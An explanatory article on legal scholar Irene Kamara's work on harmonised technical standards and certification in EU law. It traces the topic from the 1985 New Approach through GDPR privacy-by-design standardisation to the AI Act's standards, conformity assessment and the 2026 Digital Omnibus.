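# Irene Kamara on harmonised standards and standardisation under the EU AI Act

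## Irene Kamara and the place of technical standards in EU law

Irene Kamara is a legal scholar at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) in the Netherlands. She studies technical standards, which are voluntary documents that set requirements for a product, service, process or system and that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated use. Private organisations write these standards, but the European Union relies on them to implement its laws, at first for the safety of goods such as toys and machines, and now also for personal data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Kamara asks whether, and under what conditions, private rules can implement public law.

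Kamara supports a role for technical standards in EU law, with reservations. In a lecture at the University of Luxembourg, summarised in Tilburg University's *Harmonised standards as empirically informed regulation* (2025), she argued that standards can complement legislation with flexible, evidence-based solutions, but that giving standards bodies a near-regulatory role raises problems of democratic oversight and of who gets to take part. She had reached a similar conclusion about personal data in her doctoral dissertation, *Data Protection Standardisation* (2021). She saw a role for standards there, but noted that a standard may cover only peripheral parts of what an organisation does with personal data. She also saw a risk that a voluntary standard becomes compulsory in practice, which would leave a private body holding public power.

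Kamara took a law degree at the Democritus University of Thrace and worked for several years as an attorney before the Court of Appeal in Athens. She left for what she planned as a one-year break to take Tilburg's master's programme in law and technology. She then took a research post at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and completed a joint doctorate at the two universities in June 2021. Tilburg University now lists her as associate professor (older pages have assistant professor). In an interview with the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, while still working on her dissertation, Kamara said that legal practice had taught her how much the law as written differs from the law in practice. She described her topic as the less visible rules on personal data that technical standards contain alongside EU legislation, some of which may require more of a company than the letter of the law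 does.

Kamara has also worked within the standards system. Early in her career she was a trainee at CEN and CENELEC, two of the three private organisations that EU law recognises as makers of European standards. In May 2020 she joined the cybersecurity and privacy committee of NEN, the Dutch standards body. The slides for her Luxembourg lecture, *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation* (2025), list her term as 2020 to 2024. The committee follows the work of its European and international counterparts, and as a member she commented on, among other things, the draft European standard for data protection and privacy by design and by default. She has also carried out studies on standards and certification for the European Commission's justice department, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre.

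Kamara won the Individual Researcher prize in October 2021 (CEN and CENELEC, *Standards+Innovation Awards 2021*, 2021). NEN had nominated her, and its text in CEN and CENELEC's *List of Nominees 2021* (2021) said she was looking for common areas for standardisation across several laws, including the "upcoming AI Regulation". Although Kamara criticises the system, she has also sat on one of its committees. That experience gives her some authority on how drafting works in practice, but her committee work and the prize are also reasons to compare her views with those of people who have no such ties.

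### The New Approach of 1985

The arrangement that Kamara studies goes back to the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). Differing national technical rules were obstructing trade, and the Community's practice of writing a separate, highly technical directive for each product had become unmanageable. The Council wanted fewer directives, each covering a wide class of products, so it proposed dividing the work. The legislator would set only the "essential requirements", chiefly of safety, that every product on the market must meet, and standards bodies would write the technical specifications that show manufacturers how to meet them. For example, a law on toys can require that a toy for small children present no choking hazard, while a standard gives the dimensions of the test cylinder into which no loose part may fit.

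The specifications remain voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made to the harmonised standards meets the essential requirements. This rule is known as the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer that does not follow the standards must prove that its product conforms, which under the 1985 scheme meant obtaining an attestation from an independent body.

The Council required standards to offer a guarantee of quality with regard to the essential requirements, and public authorities to keep their responsibility for safety. The resolution also called for essential requirements precise enough to create enforceable duties by themselves, so that a certification body could certify a product directly against the law where no standard existed. That precision matters because a standard only saves effort when the law is clear enough to apply alone, but if nobody can apply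 the law until a standard arrives, the people who write the standard are deciding part of what the law requires.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* now governs the procedure. It recognises three European standardisation organisations (ESOs): CEN for most fields, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. None of them is an EU agency. CEN and CENELEC work through national representation and ETSI through direct participation, as the European Parliament noted in its summary of the Regulation.

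Standards fall into international, European and national ones, according to the kind of body that adopts them. The harmonised standard is a special case of the European standard, and what sets it apart is its purpose: an ESO has adopted it on a request from the Commission, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation. The name alone confers no presumption of conformity. That comes only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, which makes it a cited standard. (Kamara's slides attach the status of harmonised standard to this later moment. The definition in the Regulation attaches it to the request.)

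The Commission starts the process by drafting a standardisation request, formerly called a mandate, which sets a deadline and the requirements that the content must meet. It announces most of its plans beforehand in an annual work programme. Before adopting the request, it must consult the ESOs and the Annex III organisations, the EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation. It must also submit the draft to a committee of member-state representatives. The final request is a formal Commission decision. Under Article 10, the resulting standards must be "market-driven", be based on consensus and take the public interest into account, but the article doesn't provide a rule for cases where these requirements conflict.

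Each ESO that receives a request has one month to accept or refuse it. Kamara (2017), in *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, followed the legal scholar Harm Schepel in describing an accepted request as a contract that legally binds both sides. Since an amendment of December 2022, only representatives of the national standardisation bodies may decide on the acceptance or refusal of requests, on the new work items that a request calls for, and on the adoption, revision and withdrawal of the standards themselves. This was a real restriction for ETSI, in which companies participate directly, because companies cannot cast those votes.

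A technical committee then writes the standard. The Commission has no vote on the committee. According to Kamara's 2017 article, it approves the committee's work plan at the outset and may later attend as an observer, while the ESO keeps its independence over the content. The standards for the AI Act follow the same pattern. JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts them, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, explains that several EU officials attend plenary, working-group and task-group meetings as "European Counsellors" to spot quality problems early, but take no part in the drafting.

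Under Regulation 1025/2012, the ESOs need only "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social groups, including in technical discussions and comments on drafts. The rule has some force because the EU pays its grants for drafting only if those groups are appropriately represented and the standard is delivered on time. But only the national bodies vote on adoption, so an organisation that represents such a group under Annex III of the Regulation cannot block a text it opposed in committee. Adoption affects every member state, because national bodies must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with a new harmonised one.

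After adoption, the standard goes back to the Commission, and Article 10 provides for two checks. First, the Commission and the ESOs together assess whether the document complies with the original request, so the organisations responsible for the draft help to check it. The second check is whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission must publish its reference without delay. A member state or the European Parliament can object, before or after publication, that a standard falls short, and the Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference. Article 11 gives nobody else the right to object, neither companies nor the Annex III organisations.

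The Official Journal publishes only the reference to a harmonised standard. Kamara notes in her slides that the text itself is under copyright and available for a fee, a practice that has since led to litigation. Publication of the reference triggers the presumption of conformity, which is set out in the separate laws for each field rather than in Regulation 1025/2012. Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act provides it for products with digital elements, and Article 40 of the AI Act provides it for high-risk AI systems. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a provider who follows a standard on logging gains no presumption about human oversight. An authority can still dispute that a system meets the law, but according to the European Commission, the authority then bears the burden of proof.

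Public control is therefore strongest at the request and at the decision on citation, while the committee settles the content in between. Kamara classed the arrangement as co-regulation, in which a public authority sets the goals and keeps oversight while private parties write the detailed rules. Whether this oversight makes up for weaker public control over the drafting depends a good deal on how closely the Commission examines the finished text, and close examination takes time. When the Commission consulted on a revision of the Regulation in autumn 2025, it complained of "delays due to lengthy quality assessments". Kamara's slides listed ideas under consultation, including voting rights for the Annex III organisations and free access by default to the legally relevant content of standards. Voting rights would change who controls the drafting, and faster assessment would weaken public control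 over citation unless the drafts also improved.

### From product safety to AI

Harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label that lets a product circulate freely on the European market, have long been used in product safety. The AI Act extends them to AI, as Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have risk management, sound data governance, logging and human oversight, and to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It does not specify what error rate is appropriate for a given use, or how to test whether a human overseer could intervene in time. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to supply that detail.

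Kamara had encountered similar wording in data protection law, which requires companies to take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. In her dissertation, she gave standards the role of calibrating those measures to the risk. The 1985 resolution had called for legal requirements that a certifier could apply without a standard. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy hardly meets that description, and a vaguer legal requirement leaves more of the decision to the standards committee.

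### Main works

Kamara's main works on standards and certification, by date:

- 2017: *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*
- 2021: *Data Protection Standardisation*, the doctoral dissertation (June)
- 2021: a book chapter on certification
- 2024: *European cybersecurity standardisation* (2024), a journal article (May)
- 2025: *Standardizing Personal Data Protection* (2025), a book from Oxford University Press (April)
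- 2026: *Standards, certificates, registration* (2026), on Articles 40, 41 and 44 to 49 of the AI Act, chapter 21 of a thematic commentary from Hart Publishing (May)

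## Co-regulation and certification in data protection and cybersecurity, 2015 to 2021

Kamara presented her argument for co-regulation at a doctoral forum in Amsterdam in November 2015 and published it as the 2017 article. The argument concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018.

### Why a technology-neutral law needs standards

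The GDPR is technology-neutral, meaning its duties apply whatever technique an organisation uses to process personal data. Kamara defended this choice with the example of anonymisation in a network of connected devices. If the law prescribed one anonymisation technique, that technique would eventually become outdated, and until the legislator amended it, companies could comply with the law while leaving people unprotected. If the law banned a technique because attackers could break it, engineers might later fix the weakness and make the ban obsolete. A company could also get round a rule tied to one technology by switching to another with the same effect.

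However, the GDPR also contains duties about the design of technology. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires organisations to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" already when they decide how to process data. Article 20 entitles people to receive their data in a machine-readable format, so that they can move to another provider. Neither article settles which measures or which format will do. (The Commission's 2012 proposal would have let the Commission specify the format, but the final text dropped that power.)

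Kamara concluded that the law needs a more specific instrument alongside it, one that can name techniques and be updated as they change. Technical standards can do this, and standards bodies can in principle write them faster than a legislator can pass a law, although the standard in her own test case took more than seven years. She also argued that data protection authorities often lack the resources to monitor every organisation, and that a standard could give their inspectors a first point of reference, provided that it is in line with the law.

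### Self-regulation and co-regulation

Following the legal scholar Julia Black, Kamara described self-regulation as a group making rules for itself and for others who accept its authority. An ordinary European standard fits this description because interested parties write it, mainly to meet market demand, and any firm may adopt or ignore it, including firms that did not help to write it. Kamara called this collective self-regulation. It is flexible, and firms accept rules more readily when they have helped to write them. But such rules tend to be more lenient than government requirements, and no public authority has to approve them.

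Kamara classed standards written at the Commission's request as co-regulation because a public authority starts the work and monitors it.

This definition is fairly easy to meet, since a regulator that starts the work and observes it qualifies even if it cannot correct a bad text. In product law, the Commission can respond to a bad text by refusing to cite the standard in the Official Journal, which withholds the presumption of conformity. The GDPR, unlike Article 40 of the AI Act, attaches no such presumption to cited standards, so the threat of refusing citation is much weaker in data protection.

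### The 2015 request for privacy by design

Kamara's test case was request M/530, a Commission decision of 20 January 2015. The Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for one or more European standards on how makers of security technology, such as surveillance cameras, should manage privacy during design and production. It also asked for companion documents explaining how to do this, including roles, documentation and templates.

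ENISA's *Guidance and gaps analysis for European standardisation* (2018), a report to which Kamara contributed, lists an earlier Commission request on privacy, M/289 of 1999, which supported the 1995 Data Protection Directive. But M/530 was the first request based on the right to the protection of personal data in Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and in it the Commission asked private bodies to help implement that right.

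The initiative came from the Commission's home affairs department, which consulted industry, the European Data Protection Supervisor and ANEC, the consumer organisation for standardisation. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open standards, objected in its *OFE Comment on the Draft standardisation request* (2016) that the Commission had not shown its draft of May 2014 to the multi-stakeholder platform that advises the EU on such plans. It was also surprised that the draft did not mention the privacy work of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which write many of the internet's technical standards. The request is one of the points where public control is strongest, but by this account the Commission drafted it without advice from some of the bodies with the most relevant experience.

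M/530 was meant to fill a gap in the law. Data protection law binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A shop that installs a surveillance camera is a controller, so it is responsible for data protection by design, but it cannot redesign the camera. The manufacturer could, but it processes no personal data in the shop, so the law does not bind it. Kamara called this a paradox. The Commission responded with a voluntary standard that manufacturers could use to show customers that they had considered data protection in designing the product. Because the standard is voluntary, manufacturers have a reason to comply only if customers ask them to.

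Kamara criticised the timing of the request. The Commission issued it while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR, so it was based mainly on the 1995 directive that the GDPR was about to replace. She also objected to the term "privacy by design", because privacy and data protection are separate rights in the Charter and the GDPR imposes a duty of data protection by design.

Kamara's most serious criticism was that privacy by design was not yet suitable for standardisation, because it had no settled meaning and no widely accepted implementation. This is hard to reconcile with her argument for standards, which was that duties such as Article 25 were too abstract to apply on their own. Companies most need a standard where practice is unsettled, but the committee then has no accepted practice to write down and must make the choices itself.

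### What the standards bodies delivered

CEN and CENELEC accepted the request in January 2015 and set up a joint working group that year. According to Guarino and Rannenberg (2018), in *Cybersecurity, Data Protection, and Privacy Standardization in Support of EU Policy*, the joint committee responsible for the work started only in July 2017. CEN approved the resulting standard, EN 17529, in December 2021 and published it in May 2022. According to slides on ENISA's website, a project usually takes about 26.6 months from registration to final text. Two technical reports, on video surveillance and biometric access control, followed the standard and contain only recommendations. ETSI prepared separate documents, including one on encryption for data protection on smart devices.

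EN 17529 applies to all sectors, not just the security industry. The contents list in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022), shows requirements for the development process and a longer set for the product itself, on matters such as erasure, data portability and consent. One clause covers a configurable age threshold for children. The GDPR lets each member state choose the age, between 13 and 16, from which children can consent on their own to online services using their personal data, so a product sold across the EU needs an adjustable setting. An engineer can build and test such a setting, but would find it much harder to work directly from the wording of Article 25.

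The drafters also dealt with two of Kamara's criticisms by putting "data protection" in the title and including an annex on how the standard relates to the GDPR's duty of data protection by design and by default.

The paradox of the camera remains in part. EN 17529 provides for self-declaration, so the manufacturer itself assesses and declares its product's level of achievement. The shop gets a structured declaration without an outside check. The GDPR also has no article that attaches a presumption of conformity to the standard, so the shop cannot rely on one when a data protection authority investigates.

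Later evidence gives some support to Kamara's view that 2015 was too early. ENISA's 2018 report found that standards work had still not clearly explained privacy by design or how to implement it, but Kamara contributed to that report, so it is not independent confirmation. In April 2026 the working group began to revise EN 17529. *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists as one aim that the text should accurately reflect all relevant GDPR requirements, which suggests that the first edition did not fully do so. The long drafting period also suggests that 2015 was too early, but part of the delay may have come from CEN and CENELEC moving the work to a new committee.

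### What standards can do for data protection law

Kamara drew general conclusions from the case about the limits of standards. Standards are not law and cannot replace it. Their scope is narrow, so a company cannot rely on them alone to comply with the GDPR. They are also flexible and market-driven, which makes them useful but may bias them towards the interests of those who help write them. Kamara therefore wanted public oversight that would protect people's rights without limiting the independence of the standards bodies. She did not explain what the overseer should do when a committee uses that independence to write a weak standard.

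Kamara gave a related warning to an audience from the standards world in September 2017. In her slides for the talk, *Interplay between standardisation and the General Data Protection Regulation* (Kamara, 2017), she stressed that data protection is not only about data security. For example, a company can secure a database well even if it had no right to collect the data in it. She also called for data protection authorities and experts to be involved.

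The 2021 dissertation built on these observations by classifying standards according to whom they serve. A standard can specify which measures are appropriate to a given risk for the companies that the law regulates, or give the people whose data they process a technical means of exercising a right. Kamara's example of the second kind is Do Not Track, a browser signal that the W3C was developing. The GDPR lets people object by automated means to the use of their data, and the signal could carry such an objection. But websites decide whether to respect it. Kamara concluded that the signal only communicates a preference unless the law or the technology makes it enforceable.

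She used the term "meta-rules" for standards that help the law work, for example by giving certification bodies and authorities in every member state the same requirements. Standards can also inform legislation before it is adopted, as they did in the reform of the EU's rules on privacy in electronic communications. Most of these functions are useful but not necessary. The exceptions usually involve duties with a strong technical component, such as encryption, where a standard may be needed to achieve the goal.

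Kamara feared that voluntary standards would become compulsory for companies in practice, but she also saw a problem for individuals in the standards remaining voluntary. The legislator could make a particular standard binding, but would then be responsible for a text that a private body wrote.

The 2025 book keeps the classification and returns to the procedural problems that the dissertation had already counted among the limits of standards. According to the publisher's description, Kamara examines how problems of transparency, representation and accessibility limit the use of standards alongside public law, especially law that protects fundamental rights. A table from the book, which Kamara reproduced in her Luxembourg slides, groups the contributions of standards as follows:

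- Clarity and interpretation: defining concepts and interpreting principles.
- Implementation and compliance: applying the law uniformly across sectors and member states, holding organisations to account, and giving supervisory authorities a benchmark.
- Technology: translating legal requirements into auditable requirements and controls, enforcing rules through technology, and identifying state-of-the-art measures.

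A committee of technical experts is better placed to turn the duty to erase data into a check that an auditor can run, which is largely engineering, than to interpret a principle such as data minimisation. Interpreting such a principle means deciding how far a fundamental right reaches, which is normally a matter for authorities and courts. These tasks are hard to separate in practice, because even a test for erasure requires deciding whether backup copies count.

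### Certification under two laws

Certification adds another private actor, the body that checks whether a company meets the criteria. Article 43 of the GDPR allows the Commission to lay down technical standards for certification, and in August 2017 Kamara's institute began leading a ten-month study for the Commission that covered the use of this power, among other topics. Kamara's *Misaligned union laws?* (2021) compared certification under the GDPR with the framework in the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) for certifying the security of digital products, services and processes. She observed that the legislator had taken "seemingly different approaches" in two similar fields, and looked for the normative, practical and policy reasons.

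The two laws differ in who writes the certification criteria. For cybersecurity, the Commission asks ENISA to prepare a scheme, ENISA drafts it with experts and national authorities, and the Commission adopts it for the whole EU. The GDPR does not prescribe who drafts the criteria, so a private company can do it. The criteria then need approval from a national data protection authority or, for a common European seal, from the European Data Protection Board, in which all these authorities sit.

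Accredited certification bodies and data protection authorities can both issue certificates under the GDPR. Under the Cybersecurity Act, the certifier depends on the level of assurance. Accredited bodies normally certify at the "basic" and "substantial" levels, though a scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products at the "basic" level. At the "high" level, the national cybersecurity certification authority issues the certificate, unless it delegates the decision to an accredited body or approves that body's decision.

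Data protection authorities supervise GDPR certificates, and can order a certifier to withdraw a certificate and fine the company that holds it. National certification authorities supervise cybersecurity certificates. In Cyprus, for example, that authority oversees and authorises certifiers, handles complaints and imposes penalties, according to Legal 500, a legal directory. The Cybersecurity Act requires an authority that issues certificates to keep issuing them strictly separate from its supervision. The GDPR has no such rule, although a data protection authority may approve the criteria, issue the certificate and later investigate its holder.

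A GDPR certificate is voluntary and has modest legal effect. It lasts up to three years and counts as one element in showing compliance. Authorities consider it when they set fines, but it does not reduce the company's responsibility. A cybersecurity certificate is also voluntary unless EU or national law makes it compulsory. But another EU law can give it a presumption of conformity, and it then works much like a cited standard.

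Part of this divergence follows from the purposes of the two laws. The Cybersecurity Act is internal-market legislation, so it makes sense for the Commission to adopt one scheme for everyone. The GDPR protects a fundamental right, and the Charter requires independent authorities to oversee compliance with that right, which is a reason to let them approve the criteria. It is less clear that these purposes justify the difference in what the laws certify. The Cybersecurity Act covers products, while the GDPR covers processing operations by controllers and processors. The camera manufacturer can therefore seek a certificate for its camera's security, but it does not process data in the shop and so has no operations there to submit for a GDPR certificate. DIN expects the revised EN 17529 to become the basis for a GDPR certification scheme, which could help the shop but would affect the manufacturer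 only through its customers.

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. In the proposal, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the Commission acknowledged that implementation of the certification framework had "stalled" and proposed to keep certification voluntary. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026), the proposal would also limit the development of each scheme to 12 months.

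## Standards, common specifications and certificates under the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Kamara's chapter *Standards, certificates, registration* covers Article 40 of the AI Act on harmonised standards, Article 41 on common specifications, and Articles 44 to 49 on matters such as certificates, the CE mark and registration. It appeared on 14 May 2026 in Malgieri, González Fuster, Mantelero and colleagues' commentary on the whole Act, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. At that time CEN and CENELEC had not published a standard for the Act, and the EU amended the Act two months later. The explanation of the provisions below comes from the legislation and official documents, not from the chapter. Kamara's views come from her earlier work and her 2025 lecture.

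### Article 40 and the requests of 2023 and 2025

Article 40 applies the New Approach to AI. The presumption of conformity can cover the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission must request standards for all of them. While preparing a request, it must consult the AI Board, in which the member states sit, and an advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics. Under Article 40, participants in standard-setting should also promote innovation and competitiveness and help ensure balanced representation of interests. Like Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, Article 40 has no rule for when these aims conflict.

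Work on the standards began before the Act was law. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission issued its first request in 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. Kamara had criticised an earlier request, M/530, because it too came before the law was final. There was more reason to hurry this time, because the original timetable left two years between the Act's entry into force in August 2024 and the date on which most of the high-risk rules would apply, and the M/530 standard had taken far longer. But JTC 21 spent its first three years working from a text that the legislator could still change.

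The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Eight concern the AI system: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management and the procedure for conformity assessment. If the Commission cites a standard, an annex will show which clause covers which legal requirement, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page. A provider can therefore see which requirements the presumption of conformity covers.

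CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every six months. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the European Commission found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how they fitted together. The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests and avoid interpreting legal requirements.

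The rule against interpretation is hard to reconcile with Kamara's account, in which standards help to interpret legal principles. It is also hard to follow under the AI Act, because a committee cannot write a reproducible test for "appropriate" accuracy without deciding what "appropriate" means. The checklist may stop a committee from restating the law in its own words, but it cannot prevent the committee from deciding questions that the legislator left open.

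### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident handling. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had already published a standard on a similar subject, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, in December 2023. European standard-setters prefer to build on international standards where they can, and adopting this one would have saved them much work.

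According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The Commission later declared the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

Under a general management standard, a company weighs risks against its own objectives and appetite for risk, whereas under the AI Act, risk means harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a company whose software ranks older job applicants lower may regard this as a small risk to its business if its customers are satisfied and nobody sues, but the Act still requires it to deal with the harm to those applicants.

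This is a clear example of a problem Kamara described in her Luxembourg lecture. She noted that ISO and IEC do not write their standards with regional laws in mind, so the standards differ from those laws in terminology and scope and leave some legal obligations uncovered. Drafters may know about a law and even mention it in an annex, but they do not aim to cover its requirements. Her slides also list faster European take-up of international standards among the ideas for revising Regulation 1025/2012. Faster take-up would save time only where the international standard addresses the same question as the law.

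CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286. Willy Tadema, a consultant at the Dutch interior ministry who works on AI standards for NEN and at European level, explained its contents in an interview, *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have* (Tadema, 2026). Ordinary quality management aims to satisfy customers and other stakeholders, whereas quality in EN 18286 means compliance with the AI Act. The provider must write a strategy that sets out, for each high-risk system, how it will show compliance with Articles 9 to 15, whether it will use harmonised standards, and which assessment procedure applies. It must then be able to trace that compliance to evidence, an actual decision and a responsible person.

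Much of this goes beyond ISO/IEC 42001. EN 18286 has a clause on building and maintaining the AI system, with requirements for each stage of the system's life, and an annex maps that clause to a single, much narrower subclause of ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 covers some of the same topics, but as controls that a company can select, while in EN 18286 they are binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Tadema said that companies often mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for proof of compliance with the Act, although a mature management system gives them a head start.

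### The delay and the new dates

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, three weeks before most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard supporting the Act, so none of the standards on risk management, data, oversight or accuracy had appeared by then. The size of the task explains part of the delay. Tadema counted nearly 400 contributing experts and more than 4,000 comments on EN 18286 alone, and the committee had to settle those comments by consensus.

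Citation was quicker, taking three months. Implementing Decision 2026/2274 cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was fast for a system in which the Commission itself had complained of lengthy assessments. The Commission had used its own staff instead of outside consultants for these reviews, and those staff had already commented on the drafts, which may explain the speed.

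The legal effect of the citation is in some doubt. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The Commission nevertheless requested a standard for it, and practitioners expected a presumption to follow. The legislator seems to have shared that view, because a sentence it added to Article 40 in July 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity with requirements and obligations in both sections.

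That sentence comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislator's reasons included the delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing.

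The Omnibus also gives the standards bodies more work, because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the full AI Act regime and into the rules on machines. Until those rules have their own AI standards, a machine maker can use the AI Act standards to gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery law as well. A weakness in a JTC 21 standard could therefore also affect machinery regulation.

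### A biometric system with and without cited standards

For most uses in Annex III, a cited standard makes compliance easier to prove but does not change the procedure. A company that sells recruitment software assesses its own system whether or not it follows a standard. Biometric systems are the exception, because under Article 43(1) following a standard also determines whether an outside body has to examine the product.

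Suppose a company sells software to compare faces at a stadium entrance with photographs of banned supporters, and the law permits this use. If the Commission has cited standards for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the company has applied those standards in full, it may choose internal control, which means nobody outside the company has to examine the software before the stadium uses it. The company checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act, and verifies that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

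The same company must go to a notified body if there are no cited standards or common specifications, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied an existing common specification. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the duty applies to the restricted part. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, has access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the company's tests do not satisfy it. If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then audits the company periodically.

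The company must still go through this procedure even if it follows EN 18286, because that standard covers the quality management system, while Article 43(1) depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15. As long as those standards are missing, every provider in this position needs a notified body.

The choice of notified body is also limited. Each body's designation specifies the kinds of system it may assess, using a list of codes that the European Union added to the Act in the Omnibus. Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition have separate codes, and further codes cover the underlying technology. If the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

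If the company lawfully sells the first unit of this model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The legislator evidently assumed that a good standard makes an outside check less necessary. This assumption is reasonable for a property that anyone can measure in the same way, such as whether the software keeps a log of each match. It is less convincing for human oversight or bias, where following a standard involves judgement and the company would be judging itself. In these areas, a weak standard would set the wrong test and also remove the outsider who might have noticed. The Commission's review before citation is then the only public check on the substance before the product reaches the market.

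The rule also gives companies a strong reason to follow a standard that is formally voluntary. In her lecture, Kamara illustrated this with the *Fra.bo* case, about a private German body that certified copper pipe fittings. Manufacturers could in theory prove compliance through individual experts, but that route was costly and had no formal procedure, so hardly anyone used it. The Court of Justice held that the private body in practice controlled access to the German market. A biometrics company is better off than the pipe-fitting manufacturers, because the Act sets out a full procedure for companies that do not follow standards. Whether that makes the standard voluntary in practice depends on how many notified bodies there are, what they charge and how long they take. The Omnibus noted delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment.

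Some product safety laws similarly let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all of Articles 8 to 15.

### What an AI Act certificate does

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products, and the notified body can extend it after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the fault in time, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. The provider can appeal, and it remains responsible for compliance because it signs the declaration of conformity.

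Certificates under the GDPR and, in general, the Cybersecurity Act are voluntary. But if Article 43 requires the stadium company to use a notified body, it cannot lawfully sell its software without a certificate. If it has used internal control, it gets no certificate. A buyer cannot treat the certificate as a sign of above-average quality, since a competitor may have none simply because it followed the standards.

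The basis for assessment also differs. Certifiers under the other two laws apply publicly approved criteria or schemes, but a notified body under the AI Act assesses the system against the Act itself. Where no standard exists, it has to decide on its own what "appropriate" accuracy is for face recognition at a stadium, and two notified bodies may well decide differently. Without a standard, the decision passes from a committee to an individual assessor, often a private company, rather than back to a public authority.

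The regimes connect only on cybersecurity. A certificate under a cybersecurity scheme can give an AI system a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers that requirement. The Omnibus added a similar rule for AI systems that meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

Some exceptions in the remaining articles of Kamara's chapter matter for biometrics. Under Article 46, an authority can allow a system onto the market for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 49 places police and migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Providers who conclude that their Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it, although the Omnibus reduced the information they have to supply.

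### Common specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical detail itself, for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and for the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Recital 121, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints in *Article 41 Common Specifications* next to the article, describes this as an "exceptional fall back solution". The Commission must first have requested a standard, and at least one of the following must then be true:

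- None of the European standardisation organisations accepted the request.
- They did not deliver the standards by the deadline.
- The standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard that covers the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. This makes Article 41 poorly suited to correcting a mistake, because if the Commission has cited a standard and later finds that it neglects fundamental rights, it would apparently have to withdraw the reference before it could adopt common specifications instead. Under the recital, the Commission should also consider whether a standard's technical complexity caused any delay.

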